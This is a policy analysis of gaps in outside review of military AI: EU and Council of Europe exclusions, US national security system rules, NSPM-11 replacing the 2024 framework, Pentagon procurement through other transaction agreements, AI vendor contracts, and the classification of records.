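A dual-use sale gives outsiders a partial view of a military system. Suppose a company sells vehicle-recognition software to both an army and a police force. Because of the police sale, the civilian authority can demand the company's technical file, which may show how often the software mistakes an ambulance for a lorry. That error rate would be relevant to anyone examining the army's strikes, but the authority cannot ask the army what confidence threshold it chose or what it did with the results.

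Lending a military system to civilians should bring it under the Act, but the authority may not know about the loan. If an army builds software to track fighters and then lends it to police for a week of protests, the police become responsible for its compliance, which they may be unable to show if the technical file is secret. The authority has no earlier record of the system, since the Act did not apply when the army built it, and would probably have to learn of the loan from the police, a whistleblower or a journalist.

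What counts as national security is also uncertain. The Act covers police work but not national security, and a counterterrorism unit may use the same watch list for both. IViR's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis from the University of Amsterdam's information law institute, argues that the exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice held that telecoms companies' duties to hand over data did not fall outside EU law merely because they served national security. The AI Act's exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, which is hard to reconcile with that ruling. Governments will first decide what counts as national security, but the court may not accept their decision.

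The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but seems to have left the military exclusion unchanged. The amending regulation was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, lists the main changes, which concern compliance deadlines, the powers of supervisory authorities and legal clarity, not the military exclusion. The later deadlines do affect dual-use products, because civilian authorities have less to enforce until the postponed duties apply.

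### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The AI Act treats defence and national security alike, but Article 3 of the convention treats them separately.

A state that has ratified the convention need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence unconditionally. The wording of this exclusion follows the organisation's 1949 statute, which keeps national defence out of its work.

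If an intelligence agency used a model to pick out suspected spies from travel records, a critic could argue that the agency had broken human rights law and so had no right to the exemption. The critic would have no argument under the convention if an army used the same model to rank buildings for attack. Even in the agency's case, the critic would struggle to get a ruling, because the convention has no court of its own and each government judges its own conduct first. A military intelligence service could count as either national security or defence, and its government has reason to choose defence.

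### National security systems in the United States

The main boundary in the United States is the national security system, a category Congress defined in federal information security law. It includes information systems involved in intelligence, national security codes and ciphers, or the command and control of military forces, as well as equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also includes systems that are critical to military or intelligence missions and systems that agencies always protect under the rules for classified information. Systems that contractors run for an agency also count.

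Congress excluded routine administrative systems, such as payroll and logistics, but only from the part of the definition of a national security system that covers critical missions. A logistics system that always handles classified information is still a national security system, so an auditor cannot assume that civilian rules apply to every logistics system.

The Office of Management and Budget sets the AI rules for the rest of the federal government. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to assess its effects. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. An agency can waive these requirements, but it must report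 each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and generally publish a summary.

These rules do not cover AI that an agency uses as a component of a national security system, so under them the budget office gets no waiver reports for that AI and the public gets no summaries. Vought says this is because other policies, including Directive 3000.09, govern these systems.

The Pentagon also does not have to list its ordinary AI systems in the public inventories that most agencies publish each year. If an Army hospital used AI to screen job applicants, the testing and waiver rules would probably apply, but the Pentagon would not have to list the tool.

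In practice, agencies largely decide for themselves which of their systems qualify for the national security exemption. The White House's cybersecurity memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), requires each agency to update its own inventory of systems every year and make it available to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon. NSPM-12 also calls for a working group to settle which civilian agencies' systems belong in the category, but it has no equivalent for the Pentagon's systems. An auditor can ask for a Pentagon inventory, but the inventory only has to give the number of systems inside and outside the category.

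Software that proposes targets clearly belongs in the category, but general-purpose tools are harder to classify. An officer might use the same language model to draft a leave policy and to compare invasion routes. Whether the civilian rules apply depends on whether the AI is "being used as a component" of a national security system, so a reviewer needs to know which network the officer was on and what the work was for.

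The category does not reduce the powers of Congress or the Government Accountability Office. But neither can hold the Pentagon to the civilian rules, and they may have no assessment to read if no other rule required one.

### The 2024 framework

National security systems had their own AI rules for 19 months. In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), and the White House published its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) with it. Every federal use of AI was supposed to fall under either the civilian rules or the framework, apart from a few activities such as basic research.

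The framework banned nine kinds of use. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested the system and the trained staff responsible for the estimate oversaw it. They could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. They also could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone.

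The framework classed other uses as high-impact and required agencies to take precautions first. A use qualified if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, human rights or international norms, among other things. The framework presumed that some uses qualified, such as classifying a person as a suspected terrorist when that could affect the person's safety or liberty. It left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, which mostly doesn't cover software that proposes targets. Such software was not on the framework's list of presumed high-impact uses, but it would probably have met the general definition whenever officers relied heavily on its proposals.

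Under these rules, the army in the earlier invented case, whose software gave a clinic a score of 74, would have had to write down the software's purpose and possible failures, explain why its data suited the task, and test it in realistic conditions before using it. Where practicable, an authority not directly involved in its development would have evaluated it first. Officers would also have needed training beforehand on the danger of trusting it too much. The framework did not specifically require a record of a change in threshold from 90 to 70, though the regular monitoring it called for might have detected one.

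Outsiders would have seen only part of this. Each year, agencies had to send the president's national security adviser a list of their high-impact AI uses, but they did not have to publish it. The Pentagon had to publish the number of waivers it had granted, but not the details. Oversight officials had to report at least once a year, and to do so publicly where secrecy allowed.

The framework also had no outside enforcer and created no rights that anyone could enforce in court. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a precaution for up to a year at a time if following it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies had until April 2025, three months after Biden left office, to begin following the precautions. The framework was most useful to outside reviewers for identifying which documents should exist.

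### What NSPM-11 dropped and what remains

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 and rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. It contains far less detail than the documents it rescinded.

| Subject | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine kinds, with conditions | Censorship, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
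| High-impact uses | A definition and a list of presumed examples | No such category |
| Checks before use | Written risk assessment, realistic testing and, where practicable, independent evaluation | Testing and evaluation, with standard methods due within 120 days |
| Inventory of AI uses | Annual, for high-impact uses | None |
| Public reporting | Number of waivers, and oversight reports where secrecy allowed | None |
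| Who is responsible | Agency heads, chief AI officers, governance boards and oversight officials | Commanders and agency heads |

The remaining duties are general. National security agencies must make sure their AI is reliable and controllable and operates within the law. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for protecting civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum's civil liberties commitments some of the clearest in any US AI policy document, but finds no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement to enforce them.

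The rules for suppliers are stricter. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. One of these policies bars vendors from being able to switch off systems the military depends on. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a commander who uses AI for unlawful surveillance to file a similar report.

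Much of the missing detail may be in a separate policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. NSPM-11 required the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director to issue it within 90 days, by 3 September. The policy must include reporting requirements and should follow the civilian rules as closely as appropriate. If it follows those rules closely, it could bring back impact assessments and waiver reports.

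By early December no such policy appeared to be public. The memorandum does not require publication, so officials may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without releasing it. A classified annex was due on the same date. A congressional aide who cannot get the text can still ask for the policy's title, date and classification level, and whether it requires an inventory. The old framework ended on 5 June, so until agencies receive the new policy, they have only general law and any other policies that still apply.

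The committee that shares responsibility for the policy also provides little outside review. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it, and under NSPM-12 its four members represent the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the NSA and the budget office. Only the budget office is outside the military and intelligence agencies, and it answers to the same President. NSPM-12 also makes the budget director responsible for checking that civilian agencies, but not the Pentagon, follow the policies on national security systems.

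### How critics and supporters read NSPM-11

The privacy group EPIC objected within days. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 refers to constitutional rights without telling agencies how to protect them, and that it removes concrete steps without adding comparable ones. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

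The wording is less restrictive than EPIC suggests, because NSPM-11 separately requires AI use to be consistent with the Constitution. But foreign civilians, who are most exposed to targeting errors, get even less protection. The 2024 framework required agencies to follow international humanitarian and human rights law. NSPM-11 names neither, although it requires AI to operate in accordance with "applicable laws" and mentions minimising harm to civilians as a benefit of AI.

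Two former officials gave separate, more favourable assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, starts from the government's dependence on models it did not build and cannot replicate. He thinks NSPM-11 responds sensibly by writing safeguards into contracts and developing the government's own capacity to test. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for emerging technology, sees more continuity than change. He writes that experts from both parties have long wanted a human chain of command to be responsible for military AI, and that Biden's memorandum took the same approach.

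Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel who doubted the surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract, also welcomed NSPM-11. He is now president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, he praises the memorandum's attention to technical talent, testing and updated guidance on autonomous weapons.

The 2024 framework also relied on the executive to police itself, so Horowitz is right about the principle. But procedures matter more to an outside reviewer, and EPIC is right about those. Making a commander accountable does not by itself produce a risk assessment that a committee can subpoena. Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy, and he wants Congress to keep paying close attention. Nguyen goes further and wants Congress to write the main safeguards into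 law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. That would prevent a later president from rescinding them by memorandum, the way Trump rescinded NSM-25.

### Whether military law provides another reviewer

The best defence of these exemptions is that they leave military AI to law written for war. Recital 24 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework". That is a reasonable view of the rules, because the AI Act is largely a product safety law, while the law of war directly addresses whether a strike's expected civilian harm is excessive. An official who certifies medical software has no special ability to judge that question.

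But a suitable rule does not guarantee outside review. States review their own weapons under Article 36 and have the first responsibility for prosecuting their own soldiers. The International Criminal Court can prosecute when a state is unwilling or unable to, but only within its jurisdiction and only for grave crimes. These generally require intent and knowledge, so a major who carelessly lowers a threshold is unlikely to be tried there. The 1977 treaty that contains Article 36 also provides for an international fact-finding commission, but it can investigate only with the consent of the states involved.

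European states do face one independent court with real authority over military action, the European Court of Human Rights. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz. The strike killed two sons of Abdul Hanan, who took Germany to the court. The court accepted that it could examine the German investigation, and ruled in 2021 that it had been adequate. The judgment was binding, but it came more than eleven years after the strike and concerned how Germany had investigated a single attack. The United States and Israel are outside the court's jurisdiction.

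Some specialised laws provide for an outside reviewer. A secret US court authorises foreign intelligence surveillance and oversees work by the NSA, a Pentagon agency. In the Netherlands, an independent board must approve some intrusive methods before the military intelligence service can use them. Both bodies handle classified requests and decide before the surveillance starts, so secrecy and operational need do not rule out external review. However, legislators created them for surveillance, and neither has authority over how the military buys targeting software or sets its thresholds. Neither Article 2(3) nor the US exclusion for national security systems names a body to review those decisions in place of the civilian regulator.

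## Procurement routes that bypass the ordinary checks on contracts

When a law exempts a military AI system from civilian rules, the contract may be the fullest record of what the supplier must deliver, how the military will test the system and which uses are prohibited. The type of agreement partly determines how much of that record outsiders can see.

US agencies normally buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government contracts. The Pentagon has bought some of its newest AI through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from the FAR and many procurement statutes. It also gets some models as part of another company's product. These routes are legal, and Congress has repeatedly expanded the use of other transactions.

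### The checks in an ordinary contract

For most large FAR contracts, an agency publishes a description of what it wants to buy and lets any qualified supplier compete, so outsiders can learn about the product early. An official who wants to skip the competition usually has to justify that in writing.

A supplier that thinks the agency broke the rules can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A prompt protest to GAO usually halts the contract for up to 100 days while it examines the agency's file. Although competitors protest to win sales rather than to protect civilians, they have the money and the motive to find mistakes that nobody else would look for.

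The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 also requires suppliers that face too little competition to certify their cost and pricing data, so that the agency can tell whether the price is fair. Many contracts give GAO the right to examine the supplier's records, and without that right GAO cannot subpoena them. Under the Contract Disputes Act, a supplier in a dispute with the agency can file a claim that may go before a judge.

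These checks protect competition and public money. Congress did not design them to find out whether targeting software mistakes clinics for command posts, and they help other reviewers mainly by producing notices, files and rulings.

The ordinary checks on contracts have also become weaker. Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in the Brennan Center report *The Business of Military AI* that Congress raised the threshold for requiring certified cost data from $100,000 in 1962 to $10 million in 2025. Commercial products are exempt at any price. The Pentagon has applied that exemption to licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System, although the military needs features that few civilian customers would buy. The administration is also rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation to remove most rules that are not required by statute. An other transaction agreement for AI software may therefore replace a contract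 that would already have had fairly few checks.

### Other transactions, check by check

Congress authorised other transactions in 1989 for research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and later extended them to the whole Pentagon and to prototypes and production. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Pentagon's commitments under them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Hegseth has since made them one of two default routes for buying software, according to Toh and Ayoub.

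Two sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, set the rules. Section 4021 gives the general authority, and section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, covers prototypes and the production that follows.

| Check | Ordinary FAR contract | Prototype other transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Required, with listed exceptions | Required "to the maximum extent practicable" |
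| Bid protests | Open to losing suppliers | Narrow at GAO, and uncertain in court |
| Certified cost data | Required above $10 million, with large exemptions | Not required |
| GAO access to supplier's records | Common | Required above $5 million, with exceptions and a waiver |
| Disputes | Contract Disputes Act | Whatever the parties agree |
| Ethics rules on bidding | Apply | Apply |

Competition is required, but the requirement is loose and the public may not see the competition. From fiscal year 2021 to 2024, about half of the money for prototype agreements went through consortia, which are membership groups of companies, universities and non-profits. A consortium's manager can send the Pentagon's requests for proposals to its members, so someone who watches only the government's public contracting website could miss them.

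The Government Accountability Office (GAO) will consider a protest that the Pentagon had no right to use an other transaction, but generally not a complaint that it picked the wrong supplier. Judges on the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about which protests over these agreements they can hear. One protest succeeded in 2018, when GAO upheld Oracle's challenge to a production agreement with the cloud company REAN, originally worth up to $950 million, partly because the prototype agreement had not provided for production. Congress has since allowed production agreements even if the original request for proposals did not mention them, which makes a similar challenge harder.

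The audit clause has gaps where a reviewer may need it most. It does not cover a company that, in the previous year, has signed no other agreement giving the government audit access. Suppose a start-up with no government business wins a $40 million agreement to build software that ranks buildings as targets. GAO may have no right to the company's records and so no power to subpoena them. If that agreement lets the Army inspect invoices and the start-up signs a second agreement six months later, GAO may get access to invoices but not to test data. GAO could still ask the Pentagon for any copies it has.

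An official can also waive the clause in the public interest, but must first send the reasons to Congress and GAO. If a contract lacks the clause and no waiver notice was sent, then probably either the company qualified for the exception or someone made a mistake.

Section 4021, as published on govinfo, shields companies' proposals, along with confidential business plans and technical information, from compelled release under the Freedom of Information Act for five years after the Pentagon receives them. The protection does not extend to the signed agreement as a whole, and it does not limit what Congress or GAO can demand.

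Toh and Ayoub note that suppliers also have more freedom to keep their intellectual property. This can affect review as well as cost, because the Pentagon cannot give a committee a model's training records or full test results if it never obtained them.

### Who has to approve, and who has to be told

A prototype agreement must meet at least one of four conditions:

- a nontraditional defence contractor or non-profit research institution takes a significant part
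- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor
- at least a third of the money comes from outside the federal government
- a senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify it.

The term "nontraditional" is broad enough to include Microsoft, which GAO's 2025 report lists as a nontraditional contractor with $1.7 billion in commitments over four years. Toh and Ayoub say most of the money under other transactions has gone to the large traditional defence companies. GAO's figures neither confirm nor rule this out. Four of those companies directly received about 13% of the total from 2021 to 2024, but four consortium managers received another 39% and passed most of it on to members, who can include the same companies. The Pentagon does not have full data on who took part.

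Larger agreements need more approvals.

| Expected cost | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | The head of the buying office finds in writing that the agreement qualifies and that using this authority is essential to the project's success |
| Prototype, over $500 million | A more senior official finds in writing that it is essential to critical national security objectives, and the congressional defence committees get 30 days' notice |
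| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A senior official makes a similar finding and notifies the committees at the time |

For DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Missile Defense Agency, the director makes the finding for either size of prototype.

If the Pentagon expected to spend close to the $200 million ceiling on each of its 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, section 4022 required a written finding for each one but no advance notice to congressional committees. Together the four could cost $800 million, but the law counts each transaction separately. This does not suggest that anyone split a purchase to avoid notice, since trying out several competing models is a sensible reason for four agreements.

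### From prototype to production

Ordinarily, a supplier that builds a good prototype may have to compete again for the much larger production contract. Under section 4022, the Pentagon can skip that competition if it chose the prototype's participants competitively and decides that they completed the project successfully.

Moving software into production may only mean adding user accounts, whereas producing a missile involves a factory, a large budget request and visible deliveries. The law's definition of a prototype includes a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies", so a language model that thousands of people already use could qualify. Follow-on production includes "continued or expanded use". A trial with 200 analysts could therefore become a service for a whole command without any new competition, although an award worth more than $100 million would require notice to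 the committees.

Both outsiders and the Pentagon also have trouble tracking which prototypes reach production. The Pentagon counts production awards made through other transactions, about $2 billion in fiscal year 2024, but GAO found that it does not systematically track prototypes that lead to standard contracts. It therefore cannot say how often its prototype spending, more than $16 billion that year, produces something troops can use. The Pentagon agreed to start tracking this.

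### The law after the 2026 defence act

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, changed only the spelling of "Under Secretary" in these rules, according to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of section 4022 updated to 23 September 2026. The thresholds, audit clause and production rule above are therefore still current.

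The fiscal year 2026 defence authorization act exempted nontraditional contractors from federal cost accounting standards and limited the government terms that suppliers of commercial products must pass on to their subcontractors, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. It also widened the power to buy for experimental purposes and allowed follow-on production contracts after commercial solutions openings, a type of open call for commercial products, as GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* explains. Incumbent contractors may be less willing to protest awards to others, because defence agencies can now withhold payments from those that do, as *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* (2026) reports.

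Together these changes narrow the gap between ordinary contracts and other transactions, mostly by making ordinary contracts lighter.

### Buying a model through another company

The military sometimes buys an AI model through an integrator, a company such as Palantir that combines software and data from several sources into one product. Anthropic had its own prototype agreement with the Pentagon before their dispute, but its model Claude also reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

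Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when a model reaches the military through an integrator, the developer's direct agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses it. A private agreement between the developer and the integrator may govern instead, with different rights and remedies.

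Suppose the Army buys a targeting platform from company A, which licenses a language model from company B. B's licence requires a human to choose every target, but A leaves that limit out of its contract with the Army. An officer who lets the model choose targets has not broken the Army's contract, and B can complain only to A. A committee that obtains the Army's contract will find no such limit and may conclude that nobody asked for one.

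The developer may also know very little about how the military uses its model. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike on the Iranian girls' school, he said he did not know.

A reviewer needs the contract between the integrator and the developer, and the Pentagon may not have a copy. If the integrator works under an other transaction with an audit clause, GAO may be able to get the contract from the developer, because the clause covers any entity that helps perform the other transaction. GAO may have less access under an ordinary commercial contract.

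### "Any lawful use"

In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language allows the military to use the product for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy prohibits it. Hegseth also directed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications.

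Anthropic refused to accept those terms without its own limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which led to its break with the Pentagon. The General Services Administration has proposed a similar clause for the civilian agencies it buys for.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters cannot remove a software company's policy team, and a commander should not discover during an operation that a supplier disapproves of a lawful order. Some of the industry's critics share part of this concern. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that companies should not make decisions in war that are the duty of states.

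An "any lawful use" clause makes a contract less useful to a reviewer. If a contract bars a model from selecting targets without human approval, an auditor can check that term against the logs. If it allows "any lawful use", the auditor first has to work out what the law forbids, and the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually have answered that question already, perhaps in a secret opinion. Exemptions have also left few laws that deal specifically with military AI, so the word "lawful" rules out much less than it might seem to.

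It is also unclear how the clause affects safeguards built into the software. OpenAI says it runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety software and can check for itself whether anyone crosses its limits. Tillipman thinks this arrangement may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it can stop a use before it happens. She also asks which term would prevail if the software blocked something the law allows. The published terms do not specify this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

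### Contracts in place of public rules

Tillipman calls the result "regulation by contract". She argues that the rules for military AI increasingly come from private agreements between the Pentagon and individual suppliers, and less from statutes or published regulations. These agreements bind only the parties. The public has no chance to comment on them, and the parties can rewrite them in days, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did with their surveillance terms. If the Pentagon breaks a term, the supplier's remedy is usually money, months or years later. The supplier can leave if its agreement allows, but by then the use it objected to has already happened.

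The outcome also depends on bargaining power. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". A limit that one company negotiates doesn't protect anyone if the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a competitor without that limit.

Tillipman accepts that the Constitution and surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a contract says. Her complaint concerns the questions those laws do not clearly answer, such as how far the military may go in using AI to search data it already holds. She is persuasive on these questions, because a company has no mandate to settle them and a court is unlikely to see the contract.

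Contracts can set technical requirements that would be hard to set in a statute, such as an acceptable error rate for each vehicle-recognition tool. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) see procurement as the point where states can turn broad principles into duties for suppliers. They want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and tests, and they want armed forces to be able to test suppliers' claims independently.

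Their proposal is compatible with Tillipman's argument if public law sets the limits and contracts supply the details. It also requires people to do the testing. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support.

Officials at Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding potential targets in imagery, told GAO that their early contracts lacked well-defined requirements because speed came first, so they could not hold suppliers to account for weekly deliveries (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). They are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts. GAO also found that no Pentagon policy required officials to record lessons like this one, and the department agreed to change that. Until it does, the next programme may repeat the mistake, and an auditor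 may find no record of why it happened.

### The 2025 agreements with four AI companies

Official announcements in 2025 gave little detail about what the four companies would do. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of agreements and amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The outlet had sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

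The four companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and to forecast the risks of their own future products. They would also brief the Pentagon on their newest models and comment on its strategy for adopting AI, and in return they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

This last arrangement is a conflict of interest, as Khlaaf argues. Buyers have good reason to consult the developers, who know their models best, but the danger is that they have nobody else to ask. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's 2026 review, including the Pentagon, said a shortage of technical experts made AI harder to buy.

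The papers also show how much an agreement can change after signing. The Pentagon added deliverables and then redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and business confidentiality. On 27 February 2026, it amended OpenAI's agreement to put the company's models on classified networks. The amendment also allows OpenAI to send engineers to support combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. A section headed "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out.

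In March, Tillipman could not tell what kind of agreement covered OpenAI's classified work. The released documents suggest it was an amendment to the 2025 prototype agreement. If so, one of the most important changes in how the military uses commercial AI did not require a new competition.

The released documents for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but this is weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight. The documents to compare with OpenAI's are the two companies' agreements for classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for the Pentagon to release.

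### Which version is the contract?

One of the released documents led to a dispute about whether it was a contract. It was labelled "P00003", the number of an amendment to OpenAI's agreement, and it described special models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that the models would rarely refuse a request.

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to a version of P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the document with the disputed phrase was final, the government's lawyer said it was. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the right one would follow, but gave no definite date.

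OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and the Pentagon removed it before signing. The Pentagon says the phrase is not in any active contract with the company. OpenAI's denial deserves some weight because it is specific and would be easy to disprove if false. But neither side has released the signed text, and the section under the same heading in the later amendment of 27 February is blacked out. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, though that does not affect the documents' contents.

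The phrase may well have been only a request, but the Pentagon wanted it at one point, and its lawyer could not reliably identify which contract was in force.

The disclosure was also late. By September 2026, 14 months of a two-year agreement signed in July 2025 had passed, and OpenAI's classified amendment had been in force for at least six months. A committee could still have influenced a renewal or a production award, but not the decision to put the models on classified networks. The outlet also had to sue successfully for these pages, which few reporters or campaign groups can afford to do.

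### The case for speed and new suppliers

Ordinary purchasing can be slow. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that FAR contracts can take two years to award, by which time an agency is no longer buying innovation. A language model can become outdated sooner than that. War makes the problem worse, and Goussac and Boulanin note that in Ukraine an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy adapts. Ukrainian units can order directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products.

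New suppliers also have reasons to avoid the FAR. They worry about losing control of their intellectual property and having to build a special accounting system for one customer. If these burdens keep the best companies away, the checks do little to protect the public, which pays more for worse software.

It is less certain how well other transactions solve these problems, because the Pentagon lacks the data to show how often they lead to useful products. Some of the companies they attract already worked in defence. Google, for example, already shared a 2022 Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Speed also does not guarantee success. The Army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then ran into technical problems and scaled the programme back.

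Pentagon officials seem to find the flexibility of prototype agreements most useful early on. Of 18 weapon programmes in GAO's 2025 sample that used these agreements, ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to see suppliers' costs more clearly. The sample was not representative, but the pattern makes sense. Flexibility is valuable while nobody knows what will work, but once the military depends on a product, it needs to know what the product costs and how well it performs.

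The need for speed is also a better reason to omit some checks than others. A full competition can take months, so requiring one causes real delay. An audit clause adds only a few lines, and GAO uses it afterwards. Publishing a redacted agreement after signing does not delay anything in the field. Britain has tried to shorten purchasing without giving up its checks. Its procurement model sets a three-year limit for digital programmes, and in November 2025 its defence ministry began piloting a platform that tests AI models against military benchmarks. But Goussac and Boulanin find that public documents in both Britain and the United States do not explain how responsible-AI commitments will be met under the shorter timetables.

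### Records to request first

Anyone reviewing a purchase should start with the signed agreement and its amendments, because they show what kind of agreement it was, which version is in force, and which other records should exist.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Signed agreement and every numbered amendment, with signature pages | The terms in force, and when uses or deliverables changed |
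| Written findings on eligibility and cost | Which of the four conditions applied, and who approved an agreement over $100 million |
| GAO access clause, or the waiver notice | Whether GAO can examine the supplier's records |
| Request for proposals and record of selection | Whether there was competition, and so whether production can follow without more |
| Finding that the prototype succeeded, with test results | What the Pentagon accepted as success |
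| Agreement between integrator and developer, with the model's name and version | Whether the developer set limits that the military's contract leaves out |
| Use and disputes clauses, with dates | Whether "any lawful use" replaced an earlier limit, and what the supplier can do about a breach |

A committee can ask for all of these at once. A reporter will probably do best to start with the agreement and its amendments, since the law protects many of the supplier's submissions for five years. GAO's right to examine a supplier's records under section 4022 ends three years after the final payment.

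## Classification and the withholding of records

A reviewer who knows which contract, log or test report to ask for may still have no right to read it. Officials withhold military AI records on several grounds, and the grounds determine who can still see them. A cleared auditor can read a classified error rate that a reporter cannot, but both may be denied access to a supplier's trade secret.

### How information becomes classified

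US classification rests almost entirely on a presidential order. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute. The current rules are in President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, cited it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

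Under the order, someone can classify new information only if four conditions hold:

- the person has "original classification authority", which comes from the President or from a written delegation
- the US government owns, produced or controls the information
- the information fits one of the order's eight categories, such as weapons systems
- the official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

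Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, officials must leave it unclassified. If there is significant doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one. But the order states that the rule about leaving information unclassified creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

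Most classified documents never go through this test individually. People who copy or summarise classified information keep its marking, and guides tell them how to mark common subjects. Lauren Harper notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that the last government-wide figures are from 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. If an official has decided in a guide that error rates for targeting software are Secret, everyone who later writes down such a rate repeats the marking without judging the harm again.

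A reviewer can often trace how a document came to be classified. The document should normally identify who classified it, when it can be declassified and which parts are classified. If the decision was an original one, the document should also give the reason. If the classification was carried over from other documents or a classification guide, it should list those sources. A committee aide who doubts a marking should ask for the guide it was based on.

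### How long the secrecy lasts

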